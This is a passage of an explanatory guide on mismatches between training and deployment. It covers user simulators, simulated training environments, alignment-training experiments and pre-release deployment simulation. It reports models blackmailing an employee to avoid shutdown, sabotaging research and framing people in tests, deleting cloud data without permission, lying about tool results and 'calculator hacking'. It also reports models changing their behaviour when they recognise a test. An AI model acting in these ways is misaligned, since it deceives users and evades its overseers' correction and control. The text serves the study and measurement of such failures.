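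USI = ⅙ × (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval)

People don't score 100 either, because one group of people differs from another. The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from China:

| | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
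| Agent's success rate, (1 − ECE) × 100 | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Much of the difference between human and simulated customers is in style, and some of that may not matter to an agent. How customers give out information probably matters more. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed fragments such as a name and a postcode, couldn't identify the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method, and finished in three.

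Simulated customers also make the agent's mistakes matter less. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized and told the agent to add three bags to the booking, even though the agent had just said it was for a different trip.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. An agent that trains with these simulated customers gets little practice at asking for a missing order number or recovering from an argument.

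It also gets less out of each task. One common training method, GRPO, runs a group of attempts at the same task and rates each by (r − μ) / σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt succeeds, all the ratings are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. With eight attempts per task, this happens 2.7% of the time at a success rate of 63.6% (0.636⁸) and 13% of the time at 77.8%. Both figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which would raise both.

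A newer or larger model doesn't necessarily simulate customers better. GPT-5 scored 72.4 on the index, and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions. A low success rate therefore isn't a sign that the simulated customer is realistic.

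An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. The researchers tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. They told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The results were mixed:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 11% | 44% | 28% |
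| Uncertain | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changing strategy | 12% | 8% | 6% |

Politeness moved towards the human level, but uncertainty overshot it, and the model showed less emotion even though the prompt asked for frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The trial was small and tested only one prompt, so a better prompt may exist. But it shows that a team has to measure the simulator again after each change to its instructions.

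The study has several weaknesses. The participants were playing a role, and someone who has really lost money on a flight may be less patient. They all lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. The researchers kept only conversations that a language model judged to be good role-play, which may have removed some of the most difficult customers. Most of the behaviour scores rely on matching words, and the score for reactions to errors counts angry or evasive words anywhere in the conversation, even if the agent made no error. Three conversations per task are enough for overall averages but not for judging single tasks. When part of the study was repeated with another agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the five simulators tested ranked in largely the same order, but the researchers had no new human conversations for comparison.

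A simulator could match the average customer closely and still be a poor imitation of people who write in a second language or a regional dialect. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al., 2026), from which Zhou and colleagues adapted their calibration measure, examined demographic disparities in user simulators on the same benchmark's shopping tasks. The paper's title states its conclusion that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users in agent evaluations. A team that expects customers from such groups should compare the simulator with each group separately.

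Developers can still use simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. If a team uses human conversations to improve its simulator, it needs to test the simulator against different human conversations.

### What the automatic score misses

The quality of an agent trained by reinforcement learning depends on the quality of its reward. τ-bench scores a conversation 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 otherwise. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.168 between the scores and people's judgments.

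Neither the customer nor the automatic score is always right. A customer can't see the database, and may leave satisfied after the agent has sent the refund to the wrong card. Later audits found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks and scoring. The automatic score also leaves out things a company would care about. It can't distinguish a completed request from a correct refusal, and conversations that scored 1 got almost the same ratings for efficiency and smoothness as those that scored 0. An agent trained with this score as its reward has no incentive to explain a refusal well.

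A language model can grade the conversation instead, but it may be too generous. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey as the human customers. Its average rating of how human the agent seemed was 1.11 points higher than theirs on a three-point scale, and its rating for willingness to use the agent again was 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. If a team used these grades as a reward, the agent could keep habits that annoy real customers.

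Before training starts, a team can check its scoring by asking people to judge a few hundred practice conversations without seeing the score, then reading the cases where their judgments differ from it. If most of these cases are correct refusals, the scoring needs a separate category for them. If most are refunds to the wrong card, the score is right and the people judging are mistaken.

### Language models as the whole environment

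Building a realistic company in software takes a lot of work, because someone has to program every tool and fill every database. A language model can take over this job as well. It reads a description of the tools and the conversation so far, then makes up what each tool would have returned. (Developers can also simulate tools in tests before release, as the next section explains.)

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents learn anything useful in simulated environments. In one example, the agent asks for a customer's details, which don't exist anywhere, so the simulator takes the customer's name from the earlier conversation and invents a plausible address, date of birth and credit card.

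Their system, Simia, has two parts. The first produces examples for the agent to copy:

1. A language model checks a small set of recorded tasks, called seeds, and discards any that are incomplete or inconsistent.
2. GPT-5 or o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, receives one seed, the tool descriptions and the company's rules. It writes a whole new episode in one go, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and the tools' responses.
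3. A program repairs broken formatting and removes episodes that use tools that don't exist.

The researchers turned about 5,000 customer service seeds into 90,000 episodes, and 76 office tasks into 30,000. In the second part, the agent is trained by reinforcement learning while o4-mini simulates the environment and judges at the end whether the agent succeeded.

They trained small open models and tested them on existing benchmarks. τ²-Bench is a corrected version of τ-bench. OfficeBench tests tasks that span two or three office applications, although the seeds used only one. The AgentBench tasks cover an operating system, online shopping and web browsing. The scores are out of 100:

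| Model and benchmark | Before training | Seeds only | Simulated episodes | Simulated episodes, then simulated practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AgentBench | 32.8 | 40.6 | 42.6 | – |

A larger model with 32 billion parameters rose from 36.9 to 58.9 on τ²-Bench, above GPT-4o's 54.2. These large improvements came from practice on invented data, which suggests that a training environment can be useful without being accurate in every detail. For example, a made-up date of birth does no harm if the agent only has to learn to check the customer's identity before changing a booking.

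The gains don't all come from the simulated world, though. The episodes also show how GPT-5 and o4-mini would handle each task, so the small models were partly copying stronger ones. The seeds account for most of the improvement on AgentBench, and on the shopping tasks the simulated episodes did slightly worse than the seeds alone (67.3 compared with 68.6).

The τ²-Bench result also doesn't show that the agents are better with people, because GPT-4.1 plays the customer in that test. An agent trained with simulated customers may have improved only at handling simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues' human participants could be used to compare the trained and untrained agents with people. If the trained agent's lead were as large with people as with GPT-4.1, the skill would have carried over.

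A language model simulating a tool can contradict itself, because it has only the text in front of it, while an ordinary database stores each record once. If the model invents one address early in a long task and a different one for the same record later, the agent learns to ignore contradictions that would be a warning sign in a real company. In their final check, Li, Inan and colleagues verify the format of the tool calls and whether the tools exist, and they acknowledge that the accuracy of the content is limited by the model that writes it. A team could store each invented record in a real database as soon as it appears, so that later calls return the same values.

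### Close resemblance and variety

If an imperfect environment can still be useful, a team has to decide how closely it should resemble deployment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports evidence on this. It studies alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. All the results come from Anthropic's own models and tests.

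In 2025, Anthropic found that models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one test, an agent read a company's emails and learned that the employee who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Some models, including Claude, blackmailed him. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, almost all of the alignment data was ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but the failures appeared when the model acted through tools.

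Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behaviour arose mainly because the company's alignment training left some kinds of situations uncovered, rather than because training had accidentally rewarded it. They believe that in situations unlike that training, the model falls back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes plenty of science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

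The obvious repair was to train on situations like the test. The researchers had Claude generate thousands of scenarios that offered an agent an unethical way to reach its goal, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it declined. They also tried responses written under an additional instruction to think carefully about ethics and to be open with people. They removed the instruction before training, so that the model would learn to reason this way without it. The last dataset was quite different. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model has no tools and nothing to gain. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which cover blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

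| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, agent declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with better reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The 10,000 examples that resembled the test were much less effective than their resemblance would suggest. The agent did the right thing in every example, but the examples often didn't show why. Similar scenarios worked far better when the responses included the reasons. The advice conversations were as effective as the largest set, with one twenty-eighth as much text.

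These results don't show that training data should look different from deployment, because the advice conversations also had better answers. Claude had rewritten each one as a last step to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, worse than the unrewritten scenarios with good reasoning. The researchers didn't report the same rewriting for the scenarios that resembled the test, so it is unclear how much of the advice data's efficiency came from its subject and how much from its quality.

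The case for variety is stronger outside the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that wasn't trained on those scenarios. A team that trains on copies of its test may therefore lose its only warning without removing the problem. (A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test, which the next section covers.)

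In a separate experiment, the researchers changed only what surrounded the user's message. They started with chat environments in which a user makes a harmful request, usually with a short system prompt or none, then added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful and a person was always present, so the tasks were still unlike the tests. The model still improved faster on the tests when its training included these altered environments, an effect Kutasov and colleagues call small but significant. The method resembles domain randomization in robotics, where varying a table's texture teaches a vision model that texture doesn't matter. Here, the model may learn that a list of tools doesn't change whether a request is harmful. Because the researchers changed the tools and the prompts together, the result doesn't show which change helped.

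Training on text other than conversations also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

The two kinds of evidence suit different goals. To use a booking tool, an agent needs the exact names of the tool's fields and the airline's actual rules, which it can learn only from training that closely resembles deployment. Simia's seeds came from the same kinds of customer service as its main test. A general disposition, such as refusing to deceive people, has to hold in situations that nobody listed, so training in a single setting teaches it poorly. For Cirrus Sleep's refund agent, a team might copy the real refund tool exactly, then vary the customers, products and wording of the company's instructions.

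Kutasov and colleagues note that they ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward. If the refund environment rewards the agent for refunding everyone, good advice data won't necessarily correct that behavior.

### Whether office work can be simulated

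The San Francisco startup Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs for agents, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. Anthropic has considered spending $1 billion in a year on such environments, according to a report by The Information cited in Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*. Whether the investment pays off depends on how much of what agents learn in simulated offices carries over to real ones.

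Timothy Lee, of Understanding AI, argues that AI has advanced fastest where developers can reproduce the task itself. AlphaZero mastered Go by playing against itself, because the rules are the same in training as in any other game. Python also has exact rules, so code that works in training will generally work outside it. In mathematics, software can check a proof written in a language called Lean. But almost every office profession involves other people and the wider world, which Lee considers nearly impossible to simulate. He therefore doubts that agents will overrun finance, law or social work in 2027 the way he believes they overran software engineering in 2026.

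Some of the evidence he cites points the other way. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether a model can use documents from a profession such as real estate or mechanical engineering to produce a new one. The best score was 47.6% when the benchmark came out and over 85% about a year later. Agents are clearly improving at parts of office work that don't have exact rules. But GDPval provides the task description and the files. A real analyst may find that a figure is missing, work out which colleague has it, and persuade that colleague to send it by Friday.

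The best reply to Lee is that a simulation can be useful without being accurate. OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn a Rubik's cube in a rough simulation whose settings varied widely. Simia's agents improved after training on records that a language model had made up. Anthropic's model behaved better when using tools after training on conversations that involved none. If agents train with enough different simulated colleagues, real ones may be just another variation to them. Even the gap that Zhou and colleagues measured was limited, since the agent still succeeded in most conversations with people.

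This reply holds only if the range of variation includes the real conditions, as it does when a cube's size is randomized. The 31 user simulators mostly produced customers who were too helpful, so mixing them would still leave out the difficult ones. Customer service is also an easy case, because the participants in that study were given written instructions about what they wanted. A lawyer's client may not know what they want, and the result of the lawyer's advice may depend on how the other side responds months later.

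Developers try to make simulated offices more realistic by buying records from real ones. SimpleClosure, a company that helps failing startups close down, has processed nearly 100 deals in a year for defunct companies' data, according to Futurism, which cites reporting by Forbes. The data can include Slack messages, emails and code. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a simulated holding company, says that AI developers want the noise of real workplaces. The records can supply realistic tasks and an untidy starting state, but not colleagues who react. If the agent asks a question that nobody asked at the time, the archive won't contain an answer, so a language model has to simulate the colleague's reply.

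The archives are also a skewed sample because they come from companies that failed. The people in them are identifiable, and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Forbes that the privacy issues are substantial. Sellers say they anonymize the data, but other experts doubt this always works, and private details could end up in a model's output.

To test Lee's claim directly, researchers could give one of two identical agents extra practice in a simulated office, then have both do the same work with real colleagues. The Simia results compare agents before and after simulated practice but don't test them on work with people, and Zhou and colleagues' study includes people but doesn't compare agents with different training. If someone combined the two designs, the results would probably vary by job. Practice at finding errors in a spreadsheet should carry over well, because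 the spreadsheet is the same in the simulation and in a real office. How well practice at negotiating with a supplier carries over depends on whether the simulated supplier was ever willing to walk away from a deal.

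## Testing before release whether results carry over

Before release, a team can test whether good results in training conditions carry over to deployment. The options, from least to most realistic, are holding out whole sites or periods, collecting a fresh test set, replaying recorded use, running the system in shadow mode, and running a limited pilot. The more realistic tests cost more, and a pilot can harm real people, so it makes sense to run them in this order.

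### Holding out sites and periods

A random split of the parcel team's photographs puts pictures from the same warehouse, and sometimes of the same parcel, in both the training set and the test set. Holding out a whole warehouse prevents this. With five warehouses, the team can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until it has tested on each.

Suppose the error rates at the five warehouses are 3%, 4%, 4%, 5% and 14%. The average is 6%, but its standard error is about 2 percentage points, because the team has only five sites to generalize from. Another 10,000 photographs from each warehouse would hardly reduce it. Before the team expands to a sixth warehouse, it should find out why one of the five did so badly.

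The team should choose which data to hold out based on the planned use. If the classifier will stay in the same warehouses, the team should train on earlier months and test on the latest ones. For a chat model, testing only on later months may be a poor measure of how well it works for new users, as Seegmiller and Preum's results suggest. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, recommends asking where the time boundary lies and what share of test examples nearly duplicate training examples. Preprocessing can also leak information, for example if the team scales its photographs by an average brightness calculated before splitting the data.

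Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) collected ten datasets for this kind of test in *WILDS*, including the wildlife camera photos and tissue slides that Gao and colleagues later used to study augmentation. A standard model for detecting tumours was right 93.2% of the time on slides from its training hospitals and 70.3% of the time on slides from a new one. Part of a drop like this may occur because the new site is harder for any model. To check, a team can add some of the new site's data to the training set and test on the rest. If the score stays low, the site is probably just difficult.

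### Collecting a fresh test set

A held-out site still comes from the original data collection, with the same labelling rules. It also becomes less informative each time the team uses it to choose a model. Suppose the team tests 20 models, each with a true error rate of 5%, on 1,000 photographs. If their mistakes are independent, the model with the best score will appear to have an error rate of about 3.7%, by luck. Testing the chosen model on a fresh test set removes this bias.

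The best-known example is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which built a new ImageNet test set by following the original collection procedure as closely as possible. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. The old test set was therefore still useful for choosing between models, although its scores overstated their accuracy on new photographs.

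In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of the drop to how the researchers had selected the new photographs. The researchers had tried to match the difficulty of the old set by using the share of people who agreed that a photograph showed the named object. Each photograph got only a few votes, so some unclear ones scored high by chance. For example, a photograph that 70% of people would accept has a 15% chance of getting at least nine votes out of ten. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

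A drop in performance on a fresh test set can therefore come from the new set. The parcel team can reduce this risk by photographing parcels at random times in the warehouse, keeping the difficult images, and having the same people label a mix of old and new photographs without knowing which is which.

### Replaying recorded conversations

The parcel team can also run a new model on last month's photographs, since the old model's answers didn't affect the next photograph. Conversations are harder to replay, because each message from the user responds to the previous answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid most of this problem by replacing only one answer. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

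1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the list of behaviours and the grading instructions, then measure how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
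5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

OpenAI researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content and lying about what a tool returned, and used GPT-5 to grade the replies. They left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results may not hold for these groups.

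### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, because the prompts never produced extremist content from any of the models. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9.

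The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others:

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
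|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

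The researchers had preregistered a comparison with a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as it was for GPT-5.2. The simulation was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average (p = 0.66), so it failed this test. The score for a forecast p and a real rate r was

−[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)]

with lower scores better. For the same proportional error, a common behaviour affects this score more than a rare one, and three behaviours largely decided the result. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and the error on calculator hacking then put it behind.

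The simulation was closer than the simple forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful when rates change, which the simple forecast can't predict because it assumes no change. But a team doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it can't tell which forecast to trust for each behaviour.

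The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. In the final results, the simulation also predicted rates better than difficult prompts did (p = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected a mistake in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

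The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated search would have found it before that release. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many rarer ones the search would miss.

### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users have different conversations with the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from GPT-5.2's release and one from GPT-5.4's own release.

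- Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations should give its real rates. Any difference, apart from sampling error, comes from the replay environment.
- The two replays use the same model and environment, so a difference between them comes from the conversations.

The errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations multiply it by 1.5, the forecast will be 0.75 times the real rate. A team that looks only at the final forecast would underestimate both problems.

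The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main fault, which they have since corrected, was generating replies with different software from the real product's. Comparing the two before making a forecast can catch this kind of mismatch.

Changes in conversations could still cause problems. The releases were only a few months apart, and a major new tool could change what people ask for. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warns that estimates from replayed GPT-5.4 conversations apply to one point in time. Rates often varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

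Replacing a single reply also misses failures that develop over several exchanges. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests can miss these failures. Deployment simulation includes long conversations, but the old model wrote all the earlier replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

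### Evaluation awareness

A language model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it by giving transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or a test. Another copy searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the model.

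| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Across all the traditional tests, the model classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. It relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The mathematics results show that the model can identify a test when asked without thinking about being tested while it works. The concern is greater for tests of scheming, where the model often did think about oversight and could change its behaviour in response.

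Training can increase this awareness. In a March 2026 post on metagaming, OpenAI reports that the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a part of its training that included no alignment tasks. OpenAI also warns that models might learn to metagame without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high metagaming rates respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that suspects a warning is artificial may see no harm in ignoring it. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use. As with ImageNet, the tests were therefore more useful for ranking models than for forecasting their behaviour.

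Newer models may be more likely to recognise a replay as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and Sol received 73. When the researchers excluded every task in which either model expressed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

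Unexpressed awareness could still explain some of that difference, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, found expressed awareness in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

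### Replaying agents that use tools

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. The files an agent edited last month may no longer exist in the same form, and a team can't safely give an unreleased model access to live systems just to see whether it damages them. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools, and gave it four aids:

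- The original conversation, so that it could repeat the real response when the new agent made the same call, including any errors.
- A copy of the code from the time of the task, in which it could run commands.
- A database of real tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge model was given the real ending of a task and a simulated one, in random order, and had to choose the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

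This result shows that one judge could not tell the endings apart, which is weaker evidence than showing that the simulated tools lead to the same behaviour. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, which gave rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. In the later Astra replay, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated endings passed as real 42.6% of the time, so a team has to repeat the check for each new model.

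### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their anonymized chats released. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

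Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that public chat data was much less useful for predicting agent behaviours, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. An outside auditor could use WildChat to look for common failures in ordinary chat, but would need other data for an agent that edits files.

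### How many conversations a rare failure needs

If a failure occurs independently with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has a 1 − e^(−0.1) = 9.5% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires a replay of about 30 million, in which the expected number of failures is 3. A service with 50 million conversations a day would have about five such failures daily, even though the replay of 1 million would probably have found none.

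Estimating how often the failure occurs takes far more data. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so a team needs about 100 occurrences to reduce the standard error to 10% of the rate. If the failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, that takes about a billion conversations.

These figures assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, the team needs 50 million conversations instead of 30 million for a 95% chance of detection. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a grader that wrongly flags one conversation in 100,000 will produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure. People then have to check the flagged cases before the team can estimate a rate. OpenAI estimates that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

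The team can improve its chances of seeing a rare failure by replaying more of the conversations in which it is likely, then weighting the results by how common those conversations really are. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a filter can select 1% of conversations that contain 90% of the failures. Within that 1%, the failure occurs about once in 111,000 conversations, so replaying about 333,000 gives a 95% chance of seeing it. This works only if the filter is right about where failures occur, and the other 10% of failures will probably stay hidden. Replaying old conversations may never reveal a failure that depends on a tool the old model didn't have, so the team needs tests designed to provoke such failures.

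### Shadow mode

Shadow mode uses live inputs, so it reveals problems that a replay of stored files can miss, such as a new camera setting, a slow network or a tool that has changed since the files were saved.

A team can also compare the new system with the people or software already doing the job. Suppose the parcel classifier and the packers both judge 10,000 parcels and disagree on 600. Since a parcel is either damaged or not, exactly one side is wrong each time. Careful inspection shows that the classifier was wrong on 400 of these parcels and the packers on 200.

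The classifier and the packers can also agree and both be wrong. The team inspects a random 500 of the 9,400 parcels on which they agree and finds five shared mistakes, or 1%, which suggests about 94 in total. The classifier's estimated error rate is then (400 + 94) / 10,000 = 4.9%, and the packers' is 2.9%. If the team had checked only the disagreements, it would have estimated 4% and 2%.

Shadow mode doesn't show how people respond to the system's outputs. A chat model in shadow mode can answer a user's latest message, but the user sees only the old model's answer and replies to that.

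### A limited pilot

In a pilot, the system handles a small share of real uses, and people act on its outputs. For example, packers may stop checking parcels that the classifier passes, or learn to turn a dented side away from the camera. Users of a chat model may trust a confidently worded answer and never ask the question that would have exposed a mistake.

To measure such effects, the parcel team can randomly assign some shifts to use the classifier and others to continue as before. Suppose customers complain about 2% of parcels, and the team wants to detect a rise to 3%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs roughly

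16 × p(1 − p) / d²

parcels, where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. This gives 16 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.01² = 3,900 parcels, or about 20 shifts of 200 parcels.

However, parcels from one shift share the same packers and often the same delivery van, so they aren't independent. If the correlation between complaints within a shift is ρ and each shift handles m parcels, the team has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Even a correlation of 0.02 multiplies it by about five, so each group needs nearly 100 shifts. A one-week pilot could easily miss the rise in complaints.

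The team should decide before the pilot what result would stop it, and keep enough packers on each shift to take over. It should also choose shifts at random, because volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues. A pilot of this size will still miss very rare failures, which the team can look for only by monitoring the system after release.

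## Judging which differences are likely to cause failures

After its tests, the parcel team will still have a list of differences between its training data and the warehouse. It can't remove them all, and many are harmless. To decide which ones to remove, the team needs to know how a difference can lead to a failure and what signs to look for.

### Conditions missing from training

If the training data lack a condition, the model's answers in that condition depend on which training examples it happens to resemble. The parcel classifier might mistake a reflection on transparent packaging for a crack. Anthropic found something similar when Claude, whose alignment training had consisted mostly of chats, misbehaved in tests that gave it tools.

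A test can hide this problem if it leaves out the same conditions. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is an early example. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the system with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All of these were clear enough to judge ("gradable"), but real clinics also produce unclear ones.

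Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a deep learning system. They found a mismatch between the image quality the model required and the quality that clinics with limited resources could achieve in their photographs.

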